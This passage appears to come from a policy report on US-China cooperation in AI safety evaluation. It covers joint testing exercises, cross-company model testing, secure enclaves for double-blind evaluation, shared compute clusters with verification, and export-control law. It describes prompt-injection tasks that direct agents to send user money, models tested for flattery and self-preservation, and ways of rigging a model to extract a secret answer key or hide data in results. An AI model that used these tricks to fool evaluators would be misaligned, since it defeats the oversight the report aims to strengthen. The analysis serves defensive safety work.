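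In the later exercises, the members also changed who ran the tests. Britain ran both sets of cybersecurity tests for everyone, and Singapore ran the tests on privacy, crime and the other subjects in all ten languages. Members who spoke each language then reviewed the answers. This is efficient among friendly countries, but rivals would be unlikely to accept it, because whoever runs a test can alter the results. The later exercises also provide less evidence on whether separate teams would reach the same score.

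To save time, the network used another AI model to grade the answers. Human reviewers who spoke the languages found mistakes in its grades, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which AI models have less training data.

### Agents are harder to grade

For the exercise published in July 2025, the teams moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, and the results were less clear-cut. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent opened to do the task might contain an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

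The agent passed a task if it behaved safely. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one 14 to 35 per cent. The failures include incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, because in some of the harmless tasks an agent also failed if it could not use its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed for this reason.

The members also compared human grades with those of two AI graders. The better AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance about whether an agent should send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

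An American and a Chinese team would have more such arguments, because the two countries' laws and political sensitivities differ. They could avoid some of them by starting with tasks whose outcome a computer can check, such as whether money left an account. They should also agree on how to judge doubtful cases before seeing any results, or each side will be tempted to choose the interpretation that makes its own models look better.

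The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents. China took part in none of the exercises, yet the network tested models in Mandarin in two of them and in Cantonese in one. This weakens the argument that the network needs Chinese partners for their language skills. A better reason to invite them is their knowledge of how Chinese developers train and deploy models.

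### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also evaluated the alignment of each other's publicly available models and published the results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, among other things. The tests revealed flaws in both companies' models and gave the companies ideas for better tests.

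OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a more formal arrangement, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported in September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) summarises the terms. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have sent questions to the other's commercial models through the connection that paying customers use, and neither would have kept the data it collected.

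The plan's outcome is unclear. Rai describes the companies as still negotiating. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeated a podcast's summary that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Both articles are second-hand. A week earlier, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google, so the companies had not stopped cooperating altogether.

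Ehsan suggests two obstacles but does not claim to know that either stopped the deal. The first is that a tester could distil the model it is testing. The second is that if a competitor warns a company in writing about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. The second obstacle also applies to a clearing house, and a company's lawyers might advise against joining because the company can't be blamed for ignoring a warning it never received.

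A ban on keeping data addresses the fear of distillation, but without the records, the tester cannot check later whether a repair worked or defend its findings if the developer disputes them. A neutral third party could hold the records instead.

The episode is mildly discouraging for cooperation between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the same city, under the same laws, and had already tested each other once without obvious harm. If they struggled to sign a contract covering models that anyone can pay to use, an American and a Chinese company would find it even harder.

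### If one side repairs and the other attacks

The strongest argument against sharing findings is that a report of a flaw can help one country repair its models and help the other attack them. The danger is also uneven. When an American company repairs a closed model on its own servers, it protects all its users at once. When a Chinese company repairs an open-weight model, it can publish a new version, but copies already downloaded keep the flaw. Attackers could therefore exploit a flaw common to both kinds of model in Chinese systems for years after American companies have fixed it, and Beijing might conclude that the clearing house mostly helps Washington.

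Keeping a finding secret has its own cost, since somebody else may discover it. Suppose the chance that an attacker finds a given weakness independently is 5 per cent each month (an invented figure). The chance that someone finds it within a year is then

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 46%

At that rate, a government that keeps the weakness secret for a year takes an almost even gamble with the safety of its own systems if they have the same flaw. If only the rival's systems have it, this reason for sharing mostly disappears. A clearing house would therefore probably work best for weaknesses common to American and Chinese models, and its staff could prioritize these.

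Members may also hold back their most serious findings. An intelligence service that has discovered a reliable way to take over a rival's AI agents has little reason to report it, and other members might never find out that it knew. The clearing house would then collect moderately serious flaws, and its members would wrongly believe they had heard about the worst ones too.

One reply is to begin with open-weight models, as the pilot exercise did. But the findings could still be harmful, because a method that defeats an open model sometimes defeats a closed one too.

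Another reply is a reciprocity rule, under which a member gets full details only of findings as serious as those it has contributed. This discourages members from taking without giving. However, members will split one discovery into several reports if the rule counts reports, and will argue about the ratings if it counts severity. Such a rule also can't reveal findings that a member withholds.

### What a trial would have to show

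The United States and China could try combining joint testing with a small clearing house, using one open-weight model from each country. Singapore's institute would be a natural host, since it has led joint tests and already receives scientists from both countries.

The two teams would test both models separately and hand their scores to the host in sealed form, so that neither could adjust its results after seeing the other's. They would then compare code and records. The three institutes in the pilot explained the gap between their scores on the mathematics test and nearly closed it. A US-China trial should do at least as well on a simple test before anyone relies on it for a difficult one. If either side refused to open its records, the trial would still usefully show that governments could exchange scores but not settle disputes about them.

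The host could test whether teams report what they find by planting several weaknesses in altered copies of the models. If a team reported only the easy ones, the host could not tell whether it lacked skill or was holding back. Reporting all of them would not prove much about honesty either, since a planted flaw has no value to an intelligence service and a team loses nothing by reporting it. The trial would therefore also need some real findings, including at least one that embarrasses a company from the reporting team's own country.

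For each real finding, the host should record how many days the developer took to fix the flaw and whether anyone used it in an attack before then. Developers could search their logs for requests that match the reported flaw. A sudden increase in such requests soon after the developer was notified would be a serious warning, but the logs would not show attacks by someone running a downloaded copy on their own computers.

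The host should also ask each developer whether its staff already knew about each finding. American and Chinese researchers publish many jailbreaks, and a clearing house that mostly repeated them would create new opportunities for misuse without making any model safer.

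## Sharing models and computers without mutual trust

Open-weight models are a good starting point for joint tests, but the strongest models are closed, and no government wants to show a rival its test questions about biological weapons. Engineers have therefore designed ways for two parties to use each other's models, tests and computers while each keeps its own secrets. Companies and safety institutes have tried some of these designs, but rival states are not known to have tried any.

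### A secret test of a secret model

Suppose an American institute has 100 secret questions about making pathogens, and a Chinese company has a closed model. If the institute sends its questions through the company's commercial service, the company can read them and train its model on them. If the company hands over the weights, the institute can copy them. *TRUCE* (2024) describes the simplest solution, in which both send their secrets to a third party they trust, but the United States and China would struggle to agree on one.

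A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs code on data the computer's operator cannot read, could replace the third party. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains how this works.

The institute or the company first rents a computer whose chips have an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers. Each chip's maker has burned secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The maker also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

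Next, both parties need *proof of which code is running*. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before loading it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs a report listing the hashes, and each party compares them with the hashes it expects. The parties can calculate the expected hashes by building the software from its public source code, provided that every build produces an identical file. Each party also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

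The report contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The institute and the company use it to send in the questions and the weights over encrypted connections that only this enclave can read. The chip encrypts everything it holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. Even if the owner of the building took out the memory, they could not read its contents.

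Both parties must then *approve the code* that will handle their secrets. Without this step, the institute's grading program could copy the weights into its results file. Because the programs may also contain trade secrets, Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each party black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list of those that cannot send data anywhere, such as addition and multiplication. Each party can also give the other a fake model or fake questions to practise on.

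Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the score to the recipients they named in advance, deletes everything and shuts down. The institute learns that the model answered, say, 62 questions correctly.

### What a score can still reveal

Nobody can steal a model through its score, because the score contains too little information. A score out of 100 has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits, while a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains more than a trillion bits.

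However, even a few bits can reveal secrets if the Chinese company designs its model to extract them. It could submit a model rigged to answer normally if any question mentions anthrax and give nonsense otherwise. If the company sees the score, it can infer whether the test mentions anthrax, and so learn something about what worries American biodefence officials. It could also change the model's answer to one question at a time and watch whether the score rises, until it has worked out the whole answer key.

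Repeated tests also let a developer choose its best result. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the top score.

The parties can make such tricks harder by recording the model's hash before the first test, limiting the number of runs and releasing only a pass or a fail. More detailed results are riskier because a party could hide data in them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the last digits of numbers or timestamps, which the other side would probably dismiss as noise.

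But a score is hard to trust without the records behind it. The three institutes that tested Llama in 2024 explained the gaps between their scores by reading one another's records, which they could not have done if an enclave had released only the scores. The enclave could partly solve this by saving encrypted records that the parties can open only together, if they disagree about a result.

### Pilots of private evaluation

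The first trial with two organisations, in 2024, involved no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the British institute used PySyft, a program from OpenMined, to run a test on an Nvidia H100 chip. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing time.

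Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, when it announced tests of a closed model with secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists Singapore's AI Safety Institute among the partners. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller, cheaper models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, tested it with unreleased questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

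AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so they saw the answers as well as the score. This arrangement suits an evaluator that Google trusts. Google might be less willing to give thousands of answers to a competitor, which could use them to train its own model through distillation.

The protection was also weaker than in the full design. Google's engineers found it too hard to run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild Google's enclave software and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running.

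Enclaves protect their users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a Chinese institute testing an American model would have good reason to refuse.

An enclave appears to slow the work only slightly. Both teams cite a figure of less than 5 per cent from Nvidia, which sells the chips, but neither reports measuring the slowdown. They agree that most of the time goes to lawyers drafting agreements and engineers reviewing code.

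Larger models will be harder to test this way. Flash Lite ran on a single H100, but the strongest models need many chips working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal how a model works.

Testing agents is also difficult, because many of the most worrying tests give a model tools and an internet connection, which it could use to send secrets out. The evaluators would have to build a simulated internet inside the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its test environment, because the hashes would no longer match. But that would require recalculating the hashes throughout the test, and their method calculates them only as the software loads.

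### Studying open-weight models remotely

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University in Boston, lets researchers study the internal calculations of large open-weight models on its computers.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers can run experiments on a model hosted on a remote server. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using a program called NNsight, which turns it into a list of steps and sends the list to the NDIF server, where a copy of the model is already running. The server inserts these steps into the model's calculation and returns only the values the researcher asked for. In one example, the prompt is "The truth is the". The experiment increases the activity of three of the model's artificial neurons, and the model gives an answer with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

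Many researchers can share one copy of a model, because each experiment leaves the original unchanged. They also don't have to wait for the model to load, which, for models with at least 3 billion parameters, saves more time than sending messages back and forth takes.

Sharing matters because few universities can run the largest models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the inner workings of AI models and found that about 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 still used weak models, which scored below 40 per cent on a common test of general knowledge.

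Open weights avoid most of the secrecy problem because anyone can download them. An American and a Chinese team could run the same experiment on separate servers and compare hashes of the weights to confirm that they used the same model. But an experiment run on someone else's server is still exposed to the server's operator. For example, a researcher who sends NDIF a new way to switch off a model's safeguards also reveals that method to whoever runs the server.

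NDIF cannot offer closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could provide similar access without releasing their models' weights. But a model's internal computations reveal much more than its answers do, so a company would probably allow a rival only a few narrow experiments.

NDIF is not an international platform either. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits free use of the computers to researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can download the software and run it on their own machines.

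A German university did so in 2025. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 researchers from seven European countries shared eight chips for about six weeks. The system occasionally froze but handled more than 700 requests on one day. When the team moved its core software from Nvidia to AMD chips, the code that ran the models needed few changes, but the surrounding software needed a lot of work. A move to Chinese chips might go similarly, though the team did not try it.

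### A cluster with common rules

A shared computing cluster would let American, European and Chinese researchers run larger experiments under common rules. Singapore, which took part in Google's pilot, could host it.

Each member could receive a quarter of the computing time, and the members could reserve the last quarter for teams with researchers from at least two of the three powers. Without this shared quarter, each might use the cluster as a free addition to its national computers and never work with the others.

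All members could read the logs, which would list who ran each job, on which model, with how many chips and for how long, along with hashes of the code and data. The code and data could stay sealed unless a member challenged the job. Open logs would also help if an AI agent broke out of an experiment, because every government would see the same record.

A *limit on training* would stop members from using the cluster to train models that compete with their rivals' best. The limit could be 10<sup>23</sup> operations per project, a tenth of what the MAGIC proposal would allow outside its own laboratory. The host would have to add up the operations used by related projects, since a team could split one large training run into several small ones.

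With only 600 H100 chips, the cluster would be of little use for secretly training a frontier model. Training would take 66 years if each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and the model needed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (both rough assumptions). Smaller jobs are the greater danger, because a team could retrain an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks using far less than the permitted computation. Reviewers would therefore need to read the proposals as well as count the operations.

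The host also needs to *check that a job is what it claims to be*. For a training run, the computers can save the state of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors then pick some of the intervals at random, repeat them with the declared code and data, and compare the results. If they repeat a fraction *f* of the intervals, and a team has cheated in *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

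1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Inspectors who repeat 2 per cent of the intervals have an 87 per cent chance of catching a team that cheated in 100 of them, but only a 10 per cent chance if it cheated in five.

Rerunning a team's calculations to check its work assumes that inspectors can recognise cheating from the results. Chips often produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors must allow small differences, and a careful cheat could hide changes within that margin. Even a perfect match shows only that the team ran the code it declared, not that the research was about safety.

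Bucknall and colleagues see planted backdoors as one of the risks of shared infrastructure. The members could limit the harm from a backdoor by using the cluster only for open-weight models and for experiments they are willing to publish.

### How much computing alignment research needs

Many useful alignment experiments are small by the standards of AI companies. The estimates below use the same assumed speed for an H100, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text.

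| Experiment | Assumptions | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Study the internal workings of models with up to 70 billion parameters | One researcher's share of the German pilot's chips, running day and night for 45 days | At most 540, on slower chips |
| Test a safety method by retraining 20 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model | 1 billion tokens per copy | About 5,800 |
| Train two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with the method and one without | 140 billion tokens per model | About 8,200 |

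Researchers rarely succeed on the first attempt. Running the test with 20 copies five times would take about 29,000 chip-hours, or two days on 600 H100s.

The largest open-weight models need more chips mainly because of their size. At one byte per parameter, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would just fit on 35 H100s. Retraining all its parameters with a common method would take about 16 bytes of memory for each, or about 560 chips, so a cluster of 600 could only just do it.

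Public research computers in all three places could run the 20-copy test quickly if they did nothing else:

| Computer | Chips | Time for 5,800 H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vista, University of Texas | 600, similar to H100s | 10 hours |
| MareNostrum 5, Barcelona | 4,480 H100s | 1.3 hours |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000, similar to H100s | 15 minutes |
| Cloud Brain II, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 4,096 Huawei chips, each about a quarter as fast on paper | 6 hours |

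These are examples, not national totals. The US government has much larger computers than Vista. Cloud Brain II dates from 2020, and China has since mostly stopped submitting its biggest machines to the international supercomputer ranking.

Alignment researchers get only a small part of this capacity. The American programme that gives researchers access to public and private AI computers has supported more than 600 teams since 2024, including some working on crop pests and cancer treatment, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Heithoff and colleagues add that Europe's supercomputers are poorly suited to studying a model interactively, because researchers have to wait for a time slot and then reload the model. A shared cluster would be useful mainly for keeping models loaded and letting people from rival countries work on the same machine, and less for its computing power.

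### Methods that work now and methods that need new hardware

Verification is much easier on a shared cluster than in a rival's own data centre. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can already check how their partners use pooled resources, because every partner can see inside the institution that manages those resources. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what runs in one another's data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

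Their main proposal resembles the enclave test but checks work that a developer has already done. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model at home. During training, its computers publish hashes of the code and data, which reveal nothing about the contents. The company later sends the encrypted code and data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Software there confirms that they match the hashes, checks whether the training followed the agreed rules, and releases only the verdict.

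In joint alignment research, this could show that a safety result came from the model a company sells rather than a specially prepared copy, but not that the safety test was good.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check large-scale AI work and recommends using several together, so that a cheat has to defeat them all. The table groups these methods by readiness and adds physical inspection.

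| Method | Ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Yes | Loyal staff may lie or keep quiet |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Yes | Inspectors may see unrelated secrets |
| Enclaves in existing chips | Yes, for commercial secrets | A powerful state might break them |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Prototypes under construction | Analysis needs a separate, trusted cluster, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
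| Power meters and other sensors | Not yet | Nobody can yet reliably infer from the readings what a computer did |
| New security features inside AI chips | Several years away | Makers must design and sell new chips, and outsiders cannot fully inspect them |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that do not work yet. This would help a joint programme start sooner, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into buildings they would rather keep closed.

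Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop devices outside the chips quickly, perhaps within several months, because the devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is already fitting traffic recorders to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that others can repeat and check the computation. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up H100 servers for a government-funded red team to attack, and the team will publish its failures as well as its successes. Both companies would benefit if governments bought such systems, so the red team's results will be more informative than the companies' own descriptions.

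### Chips that one side designs

An enclave's security depends on the company that makes its chips, and the pilots used only American chip makers. Nvidia, Intel and AMD hold the keys that certify their chips as genuine. If the US government secretly obtained those keys, it could make an ordinary computer look like a secure enclave and read whatever a Chinese company sent to it. The usual defence, that the chip maker and the cloud provider are unlikely to conspire, is weak if one government can pressure both. Chinese regulators have already raised similar concerns about American chips. In 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any.

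American export controls also restrict which of these chips Chinese institutions can buy. If the partners used Huawei chips instead, American companies would have the same fears about Beijing.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to protect state secrets against a determined attack by a country such as the United States or China. The distinction is awkward for rivals because a leading AI model is both a commercial product and something intelligence agencies badly want.

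One proposed answer is *open hardware*, chips whose designs anyone can study. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems still includes creating open designs for an AI chip's security features and getting leading chip makers to adopt them. Even with a published design, rivals would need to check that the factory had followed it. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest that rivals could jointly make simpler devices, such as traffic recorders, in older factories, but this would not work for the AI chips themselves.

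The partners could also use *duplicate systems*, running the same test on American and Chinese chips and accepting the score only if both systems agreed. A cheat would then have to corrupt both to fake a result. But duplication doesn't protect secrecy and may harm it, since the weights and questions would be on two kinds of chip and a backdoor in either could expose them. The German team's move from Nvidia to AMD suggests that software can run on different chips, but both makers are American and the team did not use enclaves.

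*Inspection* would let both countries use the chips without trusting them completely. They could guard the building together, choose chips at random from a large batch and take some of them apart. They could also keep the computers off outside networks, so that a hidden backdoor would have hardly any way to leak secrets, and ban anyone from removing disks afterwards. The information barriers of the 1990s relied on similar precautions for much simpler equipment, but no American and Chinese teams are known to have tried them on AI computers.

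A contest would be a cheap way to test an enclave's security. The United States and China could each place a random number in an enclave in Singapore and spend six months trying to read the other's. If either succeeded, the partners would know not to use that system for anything valuable. If both failed, they would learn less, because an intelligence agency with a working attack would probably save it for a real model.

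## Legal and commercial barriers

Most of the relevant laws in the United States, China and the EU leave published work almost unrestricted and become stricter once people share secrets, equipment or unreleased models. For example, a shared computing cluster in Singapore would now need American approval before receiving its chips, because the United States extended its licensing of AI chips to Singapore in November 2026. No comparable rule stops American and Chinese scientists from running the same experiment on a published model and writing a paper about it. The main exception to this pattern is a Chinese rule on software flaws, which can make even a short email about a red-team finding illegal.

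### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls, which cover knowledge as well as goods. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Chinese postdoc in California reads a controlled chip design on her supervisor's screen, the supervisor has exported the design to China under this rule. The rule stops applying to her once she becomes an American citizen or permanent resident, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Universities are cautious because deliberate violations of export law can bring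 up to 20 years in prison.

Two exemptions protect most academic work. The first covers published information and software, which anyone may send anywhere. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), this includes drafts that an author sends to foreign co-authors and intends to publish. The second covers fundamental research, which BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* describes as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

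The fundamental research exemption protects a project's results, but BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes from it any controlled technology that someone releases so that the research can take place. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, adds that a project loses the exemption if it lets a sponsor approve its publications or accepts limits on the nationality of its staff.

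Results that researchers choose to keep restricted can come under export controls. If a red team discovers a way to make many models deceive their users and responsibly decides not to publish it, that decision may make it illegal to tell a colleague at a blacklisted Chinese institute. A short delay while a developer repairs the flaw is probably legally safe if the team still intends to publish. It is also debatable whether a jailbreak counts as "technology", because the regulations define that word as information needed to develop, make or use a product.

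Export controls are a more definite obstacle to research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate among the safest subjects for rivals to share. Methods for proving how much computing power someone used depend on the details of AI chips, and the United States restricts exports of both advanced chips and the technology behind them. An American may therefore need a licence to design tamper-resistant chip records with a Chinese engineer, but not to study why chatbots flatter people.

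### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

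A red-team finding prompted the order. A researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The letter gave a broader reason for the order. Officials feared the models could help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

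Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the government had the authority to do this. A deemed export requires a *release* of technology, and Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is that distillation lets users take the technology through the model's answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the regulations still do not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program inside the United States as a deemed export. This answers the legal argument well, though distillation remains just as much of a worry for companies.

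A customer sued on 23 June. Three days later the Commerce Department let selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Lifting the controls did not settle whether access to a model is an export.

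Another such order could disrupt a joint programme. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to red-team Fable before its release, yet the order applied equally to British and Chinese testers. The order also gave companies a new reason to withhold findings, since officials had taken two products off the market for more than two weeks over what the company considered a minor flaw.

### Listed institutes and companies

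The Entity List is the American blacklist of foreign organisations that officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed organisation an item covered by the export rules needs a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses by default for most Chinese AI organisations. Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek have been on the list since 2019. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which tests frontier models, joined that March.

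The Entity List does not forbid Americans to talk to these organisations, read their papers or write papers with them, because the export rules do not cover published information. This is also why Huawei employees could contribute to the 2026 Singapore research agenda.

Universities sometimes apply the list more strictly than the law requires. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the fundamental research exemption does not cover collaborations with listed parties or research outside the United States. The sentence in the regulation that creates the exemption contains neither limit. A cautious reading protects the university from an expensive mistake but may force a scientist to drop a legal project. NeurIPS also mistakenly went further than the law required with its short-lived rule against papers from sanctioned institutions.

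The list may also be growing more slowly than its reputation suggests. S&P Global, citing figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. But a separate rule, which applies the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, could greatly extend the list's reach. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that BIS suspended this rule until 9 November 2026, and that the restrictions would return the next day unless the government extended the pause. Anyone planning a project would need to check whether a Chinese partner's owners are listed, as well as the partner itself.

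### Chips and rented computers

The United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap.

Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s, citing TechCrunch. Data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips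 between two buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already owns if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

A cluster of 600 H100s, totalling about 9.6 million units, would stay below the remote-access rule's limit even if Chinese teams used all of it. That is enough to retrain the largest open-weight models, so the rule leaves room for serious alignment research. Delivering the chips to Singapore is harder because the rule introduces a general licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An organisation headquartered in the United States could avoid this requirement by owning the cluster and filing monthly reports, but China might then reasonably question the cluster's neutrality.

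Chinese chips would not solve the problem. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). An American institute might want to run the same test on Nvidia and Huawei chips to guard against backdoors in either, but it would first have to confirm that the Huawei chips had every necessary authorisation.

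The November rule also removed a control on sharing the weights of advanced closed models. The Biden administration had created the control in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. No standing rule now specifically requires a licence to send such weights abroad. Sending them to a listed recipient would still require one, however, and the government can send a company a letter like the one in June. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Beijing objected to the new chip restrictions and threatened countermeasures.

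### The Science and Technology Agreement

The United States and China have had an agreement on scientific cooperation since 1979. It gives government agencies common rules for their joint projects, including on who owns the results, but it does not fund research or oblige anyone to do it. American universities do not need the agreement to work with Chinese ones.

The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments signed a new version that December. It runs for five years from the date of the lapse and covers only basic research between the governments. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI. It also adds protections for researchers' safety and requires both sides to share data on more equal terms.

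The agreement therefore gives an American agency little legal support for taking part in joint alignment research, though it doesn't forbid such work. An official at the American testing centre who wanted to plan experiments with a Chinese institute would have to find another legal basis and justify an exception for the subject. A study of how neural networks represent information might qualify as basic research, but a study of whether a frontier model can sabotage its own tests probably would not.

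### Chinese rules on data, secrets and flaws

China's rules on ordinary research data are less strict than their reputation suggests. Companies must pass a government security review before sending abroad large collections of personal data or "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. In March 2024 the regulator exempted data generated in academic cooperation, as long as it contains no important data or personal information. A table of test scores for a public model should qualify. Logs of real conversations with a chatbot probably would not, since they are full of personal information.

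State secrecy is a more serious risk because people may not know what counts as a secret. A revision of China's secrecy law that took effect in May 2024 also protects "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked from a public body. A researcher at a state institute might reasonably ask her superiors before describing a failed safety experiment to an American, and they might find it safer to refuse.

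China also licenses exports of certain technologies. In 2020 it added speech recognition and personalised content recommendation to its list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. No entry covers alignment methods as such. But regulators can change the list quickly, and a closed Chinese model that included a listed technology could need a licence before its developer gave the weights to foreigners.

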